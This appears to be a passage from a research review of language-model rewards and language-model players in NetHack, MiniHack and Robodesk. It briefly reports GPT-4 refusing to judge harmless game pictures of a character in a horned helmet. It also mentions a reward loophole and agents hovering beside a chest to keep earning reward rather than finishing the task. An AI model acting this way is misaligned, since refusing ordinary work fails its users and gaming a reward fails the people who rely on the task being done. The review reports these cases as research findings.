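Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues accurately call MaestroMotif "zero-shot" because it needs no training on the task it is tested on. But people had already supplied a lot of knowledge about such tasks by choosing the five skills and describing the training schedule. They also designed the benchmark, and its tasks closely match the skills. The Merchant covers the shop tasks, the Worshipper covers the altar task, and an agent needs the Ascender and Descender to move between branches.

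The choice of tasks is defensible, because the researchers took the landmarks from an illustrated guide for players, and every serious player passes through most of them. Testing for the Oracle's level rather than the Oracle herself also avoids the hallucinated-Oracle loophole. But a benchmark written by other people after the skills were fixed would better test how far the skills can be recombined. The researchers acknowledge that no program can produce behaviour that the available skills don't cover.

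They also write that a user only has to describe the task in natural language. For the sequence with the mines and the Oracle, the prompt contained much more than a task description. It explained how the two branches connect and pointed the model to two existing methods for moving between them. It also stated that running the Discoverer in the mines would find food, and that the agent should then head straight for Delphi without exploring. The prompt therefore supplied most of the plan, and the language model turned it into working code.

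The program also takes as input the level where the mines branch off. This level varies from game to game, and a human player has to find it by exploring. If it came from the game's internal data rather than from what the agent had seen, MaestroMotif had an advantage that the separately trained agents lacked.

### Whether the skills need a language model's rewards

The experiments don't separate the benefit of having skills from the benefit of rewarding them with Motif. A person could write the reward for the Descender or the Ascender in one line of code, as the change in dungeon level. A reward for sensible trading would be harder to write. The obvious control would keep the generated programs and replace as many of the five rewards as possible with simple hand-written ones.

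Later work suggests that skills help a great deal even without such rewards. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* used skills written entirely as code, and GPT-5 got much deeper into the game when it chose among these skills than when it chose individual actions.

*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) kept reinforcement learning but replaced the generated program with a controller that learns along with the skills. The controller chooses a skill and how many steps to run it, so nobody has to write rules for when a skill stops. The two skills had hand-written rewards, one for gaining score and one for gaining health. After 30 billion steps, this agent outscored ordinary agents, including one that received both rewards as a weighted sum. An agent with a controller but only the game score as a reward did no better than the ordinary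 agents, so the division into skills was not enough by itself.

In the same experiments, Motif's agent still outscored the agent trained on the score, even after 30 billion steps, 15 times as many as in the original paper. Adding Motif's reward to the score skill significantly improved the result again. A language model's preferences can therefore improve a hierarchical agent, at least when the aim is a high score.

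Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, went further with hand-written rewards alone. They used five: for revealing new parts of the map, going up a level, improving armour, eating, and gaining experience. Their controller doesn't pick one reward at a time but sets a weight $\rho_i$ for each, and the agent then pursues the sum

$$r_t=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\rho_i R^{\,i}_t$$

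until the controller chooses new weights. After 40 billion steps, it was the only agent in their comparison that regularly visited both the mines and the Oracle's level. It also found the entrance to a further branch, Sokoban, about twice as often as the next best agent. That entrance is a staircase *up*, so an agent that only ever descends will miss it.

Matthews and colleagues attribute the benefit of their controller to better exploration, because varying how far ahead it looked had little effect. Researchers often expect a controller to help because it can plan over longer periods.

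These agents trained for ten times as many steps as MaestroMotif's network and had more commands available, so their results can't be compared directly with its 46% and 29%. The results do show that an agent can learn to move between NetHack's branches without a language model. Unlike MaestroMotif, the agents can't take on a new sequence without retraining, because their controller learns only to reveal as much of the map as possible.

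## 2025 and 2026: the method applied to images and other environments

Motif depends on the text messages NetHack displays to describe game events. Most environments have nothing similar. A robot's camera, for example, produces images without any text saying that a drawer has opened. Applying the method there requires either a program that describes events or an annotator that can judge images directly.

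Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) chose the second option in *SENSEI*. As the annotator, they used versions of GPT-4 that accept images as well as text (vision-language models).

### Comparing pictures

They tested SENSEI in MiniHack and Robodesk. MiniHack builds small tasks out of NetHack's rooms, objects and rules. In its KeyRoom task, the character has to fetch a key in a large room and unlock a smaller room that contains the exit. In KeyChest, which the researchers designed, the key and a locked chest are in different rooms of a maze. Robodesk simulates a robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet.

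As with Motif, the work starts with recordings, here collected with Plan2Explore, an earlier method that rewards an agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict. The agent explored for 500,000 steps in MiniHack and a million in Robodesk. GPT-4 then compared 100,000 pairs of images for each MiniHack task and 200,000 for Robodesk, and a small image network learned to predict GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 judged each Robodesk pair from two camera angles, at $0.002 per pair for one and $0.004 for the other, so the Robodesk annotations cost about $1,200.

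The agent had no task at this stage, so the prompt used interestingness rather than progress as the criterion for comparing pictures. Because "interesting" is vague, the prompt also included hints, similar to Motif's sentence about monsters, gold and stairs. In Robodesk, holding an object or pushing a button counted as interesting, but stretching the arm into empty air did not.

Sancaktar and colleagues also tested the method without the hints. GPT-4 first described a picture of the desk and listed what might be worth exploring there, then judged the pairs with that answer as context. The resulting agents interacted with objects about as often as they had with the hints, so GPT-4 could supply this knowledge itself.

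In sample games, the reward jumped just before the character picked up the key, an anticipatory reward like Motif's for opening doors. It rose again when the character, carrying the key, stood at the locked door or chest. In Robodesk, the reward peaked when the arm opened the drawer or pushed a block.

### Uncertainty in place of the count

Motif discourages repetition by counting messages within an episode, which works because NetHack prints the same words each time a door opens. Two camera images are almost never identical, so SENSEI instead uses the agent's uncertainty about what will happen next.

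The agent uses the DreamerV3 algorithm to learn a world model, a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions. The model compresses each situation into a list of $J$ numbers, $z$, and the agent can practise on imagined sequences of these lists. SENSEI also trains the world model to predict the interestingness reward, $\hat r^{\text{sem}}$, so imagined sequences have rewards even though they contain no pictures for the reward model to score.

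Eight further networks each predict the next $z$. Their predictions agree where the agent has a lot of experience and differ where it has little, so their variance can serve as a reward for trying unfamiliar things:

$$r^{\text{dis}}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\operatorname{Var}_n\big(\hat z^{\,n}_{j}\big),$$

where $\hat z^{\,n}_j$ is network $n$'s prediction for the $j$-th number. The agent then pursues the sum

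$$r^{\text{expl}}=\alpha\,\hat r^{\text{sem}}+\beta\,r^{\text{dis}},$$

with weights that switch when the situation is interesting enough.

| Environment | Counts as interesting | $\alpha$, $\beta$ elsewhere | $\alpha$, $\beta$ in interesting situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeyRoom | top 10% | 1, 0.1 | 0.3, 1 |
| KeyChest | top 10% | 1, 0.05 | 0.25, 1 |
| Robodesk | top 25% | 1, 0 | 0.1, 1 |

An agent in an empty part of the room therefore heads for something interesting, such as the key. Once there, it gets more reward by trying actions whose results it can't predict. If it can already predict what will happen there, crossing the threshold can lower its reward, because interestingness then counts for less.

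In Robodesk, Sancaktar and colleagues tried six pairs of fixed weights, and none did as well as the switch. With a high fixed weight on interestingness, the arm mostly interacted with the drawer, the buttons and one of the blocks.

### What the agents found

In MiniHack, SENSEI's agents interacted with keys, locked doors and chests more often than Plan2Explore's during 500,000 steps of exploration, averaged over ten seeds. They also completed both tasks more often, without any reward for doing so.

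Agents with the interestingness reward alone often picked up the key in KeyRoom but then explored too little to find the door. In KeyChest they carried the key to the chest and hovered beside it. Sancaktar and colleagues explain that these agents had no real incentive to open the chest, because opening it ends the episode. The agents probably even had an incentive to keep it closed. If standing at the chest with the key earns a reward at every step, an agent that opens it loses all later rewards. Klissarov and colleagues had avoided this problem in their staircase tasks. The hovering agents also lacked any substitute for Motif's count, so their failure is weak evidence of how full Motif would have done.

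The researchers then used the world models as a starting point for learning the tasks. Agents that started from SENSEI's world model learned faster than agents that started from Plan2Explore's or from scratch. On KeyRoom, PPO needed more than 20 million steps to succeed consistently, and Sancaktar and colleagues put SENSEI's advantage at roughly a hundredfold. That figure leaves out the 500,000 steps of recording and 500,000 steps of exploring that came before SENSEI began on the task. With those million steps included, the advantage is closer to twentyfold. The preparation would be easier to justify if several tasks shared one world model.

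In Robodesk, across only three seeds, SENSEI's agents interacted with most objects more often than agents trained with Plan2Explore or RND did. Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm, which sometimes solved a task by accidentally pushing a block off the table. RND mostly moved the arm around the middle of the desk, where the buttons are. Agents interacted with objects even more often when hand-written rules replaced GPT-4 as the annotator, so GPT-4's annotations helped but were far from perfect.

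The reward can also supplement a task's own reward. Sancaktar (2025) reported in a social media post that SENSEI was the only one of three methods to win the first gym badge in Pokémon Red within two million steps.

### Telling the annotator the task

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) had already trained rewards on comparisons of images, but it gave the annotator a description of the task. For a robot that had to sweep a cube into a hole, the description was to "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole". The annotator, usually Google's Gemini-Pro, compared images from the agent's own training, and the reward model kept training alongside the agent, as in ONI. Unlike Motif, RL-VLM-F discarded pairs for which the annotator had no preference.

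The method outperformed every other tested reward from a pretrained model on seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to folding cloth. On six, it matched or beat an agent trained on comparisons made with the benchmark's real reward. One of the other methods used the same vision-language model to score each image from 0 to 1. On the drawer-opening task, nearly all the scores were probably 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. Comparisons avoid this problem because one failed attempt can still be better than another.

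A reward based on a named task serves only that task. SENSEI's reward can help an agent prepare for tasks that nobody has chosen yet, but only if GPT-4's judgments of what is interesting happen to cover what those tasks require.

### A reward model no better than chance

*What Is Worth Representing?*, from September 2026, tested a version of Motif as a baseline for a different kind of system, and that version failed. The paper's main proposal is representational empowerment, which measures how much a new concept increases what an agent can then model and plan. A language model proposes concepts such as "locked" or "holding", and the system keeps those that let the agent reach enough additional goals.

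One test environment was BabyAI, a grid world of keys, balls, boxes and doors in which each game comes with a written mission, such as picking up a particular key. For the Motif baseline, an RND agent explored each training level, and a program turned its play into captions that listed the visible objects, their distances and the agent's chosen action. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compared 5,000 pairs of captions per level without seeing the mission. The reward model trained on these comparisons predicted DeepSeek-R1's preferences on held-out pairs with 50.2% accuracy, which is chance level.

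The researchers attribute this to the annotator not knowing the mission, since turning left, picking something up and doing nothing can each be right depending on the goal. In their example, two captions list the same objects and differ only in the action, which is "do nothing" in one and "pick up the front object" in the other. DeepSeek preferred doing nothing because picking up an object was unnecessary for a "goto task", which it had invented. Across the dataset, 78.8% of its answers referred to a goal or mission in this way.

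This is a good explanation of why the preferences were poor guides to the mission, but it doesn't fully explain the 50.2%. That figure measures how well the reward model predicted DeepSeek's answers, not whether the answers were right. If DeepSeek had always imagined the same "goto" mission, its answers would have been wrong for other missions but easy to predict. Accuracy at chance means the answers were inconsistent or the reward model couldn't learn them.

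The reward model may be at fault, for two reasons. It was trained on only a hundredth as many pairs per level as Motif's, far fewer than the smallest dataset on which Motif had worked. It may also have lacked the action as an input. The paper describes it as an image network like the agent's own, with one output, and doesn't mention an input for the action. Without one, it would give the same value to two situations that differ only in the action, and so predict even odds for every such pair, however long it was trained. DeepSeek's most reliable judgment that didn't depend on a mission was about walking into walls, which also requires knowing the action.

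The captions also differed from a NetHack message like "You kill the newt!" in that "pick up the front object" describes only what the agent tried to do, not what happened. No object in the printed part of the example is directly in front of the agent, so the attempt may have had no effect.

The paper makes an error about the original method that is relevant to its diagnosis. It states that Motif was first demonstrated on Crafter, where an annotator can judge play from health, resources and crafting without knowing the task. Klissarov and colleagues demonstrated it on NetHack, and their annotator had no access to the character's health. The contrast with BabyAI still holds in a weaker form, because NetHack has one overall goal that Llama 2 knew about, while BabyAI's goal changes from game to game.

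The researchers withheld the mission from Motif's annotator because they wanted knowledge that would carry over to other goals. But the agent still received the mission's reward, and another baseline generated a separate reward function for each mission, so Motif's annotator had unusually little information. The researchers conclude that preferences cannot provide a task-independent reward in this setting. SENSEI makes that doubtful, since its annotator didn't know the agent's later task in Robodesk either. Asking DeepSeek which situation was more interesting might have produced a consistent preference for holding keys and opening doors.

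Results from a second test environment, based on the game Zelda, are another reason for caution. Motif's agents succeeded in 18% of games on new levels, compared with 3% for PPO with a novelty bonus. A reward with no signal can't explain that lead, but the Motif agents also had a larger network, which might.

### What the method needs

The method needs events in a form that the annotator can judge, and images provide this less reliably than NetHack's messages. Robodesk's standard camera angle often hid objects, so Sancaktar and colleagues moved the camera and added a second view for the annotator. GPT-4's answers for the two views agreed on only 69.7% of pairs, and the researchers dropped the rest. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because they used a different version of GPT-4 for each view.

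Annotation also requires knowledge of what matters in the environment. GPT-4 sometimes mistook the staircase where the character had entered for the exit, much as Llama 2 had mistaken a staircase up for a way deeper into the dungeon. The researchers replaced the entry staircase with plain floor in the pictures. GPT-4 also sometimes refused to judge pictures of the usual character, possibly because of its horned helmet, so they made every character look like a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt. Judging pictures of a desk with a drawer requires less specialized knowledge. In BabyAI, general knowledge would not have revealed the mission.

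The recordings have to include the important events. Motif worked almost as well after Klissarov and colleagues discarded three quarters of the pairs, so Sancaktar and colleagues overstate the requirement when they write that it needs exhaustive coverage. But their own agents clearly depended on what the recordings contained. With Plan2Explore's recordings and the hand-written annotator, the agents concentrated on the cabinet and one block, which the outstretched arm had tended to hit. With recordings from a method that had access to the objects' exact positions, they also used the ball, the other block and the drawer.

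Interesting moments were rare in the Robodesk recordings, so the researchers used their hand-written rules to select pairs with a clear contrast. This weakens their claim that the process can run without outside knowledge of the environment. They expect a larger random sample would make the selection unnecessary.

Progress also has to be visible in a single event. A MiniHack picture shows the squares around the character but not what the character is carrying, so the prompt stated in words whether it had the key, and the reward model received this as a yes-or-no input. The image version of the method still relied on text for the most important fact in both tasks. Wang and colleagues state that their method assumes pictures reveal how well the agent is doing. They found that their annotator made more mistakes when two pictures showed similar progress. In three tasks they made the robot invisible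 so that the annotator would focus on the object it was moving. MaestroMotif's annotator received changes over 100 steps for a related reason. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest replacing single pictures with short videos for robots.

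## Language models as judges and as players of NetHack, 2023 to 2026

Motif and its successors use a pretrained model to judge play and train a separate agent to play the game. That division made sense in 2023, when the Motif researchers tried letting a language model choose the actions and it made no progress. By September 2026, however, a language model had won the game.

### The same model in both roles

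*BALROG* reports that GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, even though it correctly said that rotten food was very dangerous when asked. Judging is easier than playing here because a judge is given the relevant question, while a player has to think of it at the right moment, among thousands of other decisions.

Two Llama models have served both as judges and as players. In *Playing NetHack with LLMs*, Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2024) built NetPlay, in which a language model picks from ready-made skills such as exploring a level or picking up an item. They tried a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the size that produced Motif's rewards, but it could not use the skills correctly.

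The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has also been used both as a player and as a judge. When it chose basic actions in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, it averaged 22 points and rarely left the first level. As ONI's annotator, it supplied rewards for other agents, whose scores Zheng and colleagues plot on an axis that runs to about 2,000 points. The two results are not directly comparable, because ONI's agents also received the game score as a reward and trained for two billion steps, while Llama as a player had no training in the game and at most 5,000 steps per episode.

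### Four kinds of reward against direct play

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared language models as judges and as players more systematically in October 2024. Their player, GPT-4o, received examples of good play, reasoned step by step, and criticised and revised its choices before acting. The rewards came from weaker, openly available models (Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images), so the choice of models favoured the player.

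For each reward, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues trained an agent that received nothing from the environment's own reward, and they averaged the results over ten seeds. They tested four ways of getting the reward:

| Method | How it produces a reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| comparison | the model picks which of two observations shows more progress | the only method that worked in all four environments |
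| direct score | the model gives an observation a number from 0 to 5 | nearly as good on the web tasks, further behind on NetHack |
| code | the model writes a program that computes the reward | depended heavily on what information the program could read |
| similarity | an encoder measures how closely an observation matches a description of the goal | worst overall |

GPT-4o's direct play matched the comparison-trained agents only on MiniWob-Hard, a set of five web tasks that includes ticking checkboxes and playing tic-tac-toe. It did poorly on Wordle, NetHack and MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. An action on a web page can be a click on a named button, which is easy to express in words, while a robot arm needs a rapid series of small movements. In MaestroMotif's tests two months later, a language-model player also did poorly, almost never reaching the Gnomish Mines.

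Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues suspected that the models couldn't predict what their actions would do. A model asked to predict the next observation was right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% on Wordle and 0% on NetHack. This would explain why judging is easier, since a judge sees an event that has already happened, while a player has to foresee it. The 0% may exaggerate the problem, because few human players could write out the next NetHack screen exactly. But the model still did relatively poorly on an easier test, in which it had to tell the real next observation or the real action from a random one. The researchers add that the Wordle results point to other causes as well.

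Comparisons did not always outperform reward code. On MetaWorld, GPT-4o's reward code had a success rate of 0% when it worked from images alone, 79% with an expert demonstration, and 76% with direct readings of the robot's state and background knowledge about the environment. PaliGemma's preferences reached 72% without any of this help, which is level with the two higher results given the margins of error. These preferences weren't quite comparisons, because the printed prompt has the model judge whether each image satisfies the task, one image after the other.

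On one MetaWorld task, sweeping an object into a target, the preference-based reward led to only 15% success. PaliGemma evidently could interpret little of what the images showed. Training it on about 100 captioned images helped a lot and barely affected its performance on general tests. Training it directly to choose the robot's actions could also raise success, but any significant gain came with a loss of previous knowledge. The researchers conclude that direct training may be better if only performance on the task matters.

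The study's design limits what it shows about acting. The researchers wanted the same conditions everywhere, so they restricted every player to the environment's basic actions. Later work found that this restriction matters a great deal in NetHack.

### Ready-made skills

In 2024, Jeurissen and colleagues tested NetPlay, which gives a language model skills that handle much of the low-level work, but the model still played poorly. They told GPT-4 Turbo to win the game with a Valkyrie, one of NetHack's strongest starting characters, and it averaged 285 points over 20 games. A short list of hand-written rules that used the same skills averaged 250. The difference is well within the noise, so the language model added little. Autoascend, the rule-based program that won the 2021 NetHack competition, averaged 11,342.

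Many of NetPlay's games ended because it got stuck. When a peaceful creature stood in its way, a prompt appeared to confirm an attack. The model answered no, then tried to walk through the creature again. Advice based partly on autoascend's strategy raised the average score to 405 points over ten games.

In small test rooms, the model often had the right goal but got a detail wrong. When Jeurissen and colleagues told it to hit a statue with a wand, it usually stood on the statue and zapped itself, succeeding in one of five attempts. When they told it to stand beside the statue and aim at it, it succeeded in all five.

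Results on the *BALROG* benchmark were similarly poor at first. Its progression metric runs from 0% at the start to 100% for a win. On BALROG's results page, *NetHack Learning Environment*, the best early model was OpenAI's o1-preview with 1.57%, while GPT-4o had 0.37%.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* measured how much the choice of actions contributes. Its library has 78 skills written as ordinary code, for jobs such as exploring, fighting and opening doors. A skill stops if the character loses health or a new enemy appears, and the language model then chooses again. GPT-5, the best of the 14 models in the test, played 32 games with each set of actions:

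| GPT-5 | Basic actions | Coded skills |
|---|---|---|
| average progression | 1.78% | 4.64% |
| average game score | 233 | 1,279 |
| games reaching level 4 | 3% | 84% |
| games reaching the Gnomish Mines | 3% | 47% |
| tokens per game | 13.9 million | 2.0 million |
| cost per game | $50.41 | $6.44 |

The model was the same in both columns, so much of its failure with basic actions came from having to specify every keypress. However, people wrote the skills, which contain a good deal of knowledge about how to play.

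Training also improved play. The same study trained Qwen-3.5-4B, a much smaller model, first to imitate a larger model's games and then by reinforcement learning on the game score. With skills, it averaged 5.25% progression over three runs, about the same as GPT-5, which the study did not train. Such a player could in principle be trained with a reward like Motif's, but the study did not test one.

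### Memory, and a complete win

GPT-5's figures are no longer close to the best reported. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on coding agents, which are language models that can read files and run programs. It logs every observation and action, and the agent searches the log with code when it needs earlier information. An agent could submit up to 30 actions at a time and take up to 20,000 per game.

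Each agent played five games in a row on a fixed random seed and kept its log from one game to the next. With GPT-5.6, the best of the five games averaged 24.5% progression over ten series, compared with 13.5% for the same coding agent without the log. With the open-weight model Kimi K3, the figures were 11.3% and 5.1%. The log made a modest difference in the first game, so most of the benefit came from learning across games. Because the seed stayed the same, some of that learning may have been specific to that dungeon.

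The best first game reached 25.7%, and the best game in any series reached 40.8%. For comparison, Fox and colleagues report that the best of five GPT-6 Astra games on the *BALROG* leaderboard reached 20.6%. The standard agent there sees only the last 16 observations and has no tools. All three figures are for single best games, so they aren't comparable to GPT-5's averages.

GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on a public server on 21 September 2026, playing a dwarven Valkyrie for 37,140 turns. The blogger Kenny, who set up the attempt and describes it in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026), believes it was the first win by a language-model agent. Kenny had spent months building an interface by hand for earlier models, but Astra built the whole interface itself, including helper programs for tedious jobs and files that served as its memory. It came close on the first attempt and won on the third. It was allowed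 to consult references, including NetHack's source code.

Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) object in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that such wins, by both hand-written bots and AI models, have depended on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly characters. The point about characters is fair, since autoascend also did best with Valkyries. The role of luck is harder to assess, because one win in three attempts is compatible with almost any success rate.

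Ryan and his co-authors work for Antithesis, a software-testing company whose own system searches for a sequence of moves that wins a given game. It finds one within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. Searching this way is a different problem from playing one game with one life. AI agents helped direct the search, so the result also doesn't test a language model choosing each move.

### What each use costs and needs

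A language-model judge is expensive only once, when it annotates the dataset, whereas a language-model player is expensive in every game. GPT-5 cost $50.41 for a game of at most 5,000 basic actions, or at least one cent per action. At one cent per action, the two billion steps on which a Motif agent trains would cost $20 million. Motif's annotation took roughly 360 hours on an old type of GPU. At an assumed price of one dollar per hour, annotating the whole dataset would cost about as much as seven GPT-5 games.

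The difference in speed is similar. In ONI's setup, a player that had to wait for the language model at every step would have run almost 3,000 times slower.

| | Judge, as in Motif | Player |
|---|---|---|
| when the language model runs | before the agent trains | throughout every game |
| speed of play | about 20,000 steps a second in training | one model response per action, skill or batch of actions |
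| what it needs | messages about events, recorded games, and a simulator that can run for billions of steps | a readable screen, and preferably skills, memory or the ability to write code |
| to change the aim | new annotations and a new training run | a new instruction |
| furthest result in NetHack | beginner-level scores and progress in the upper dungeon | a complete win |

The last row is not a controlled comparison of judging and playing. Motif's results are game scores and success rates on short tasks, from a small network with a fixed set of actions and a 2023 annotator. The language-model players' results are progression percentages, some averages and some single best games, with different characters, step limits and tools. These scores can't be ranked together, but a complete win is still far beyond anything that agents trained on Motif-style rewards have achieved.

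Astra's win removes one reason for using a language model only as a judge, which was that it couldn't play. Nobody has tested how well Astra judges NetHack events, so the win doesn't show that playing has become easier than judging. The cost argument still applies wherever an agent must act many times a second or play millions of games.

The two uses have also become more alike. Astra's helper programs carry out steps that would otherwise each need a response from the model, much as Motif's reward model spares the annotator from judging every message. Code is easier to inspect and change than a trained network and doesn't require billions of practice steps, but whoever or whatever writes it must know in advance how to do the job.

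No published study appears to have rerun Motif in NetHack with a 2026 model as its annotator. The most informative test would use messages from deep in the dungeon, since Motif's original recordings contained few of them. Recordings of games like Astra's could now supply these messages, because the method needs only observations.
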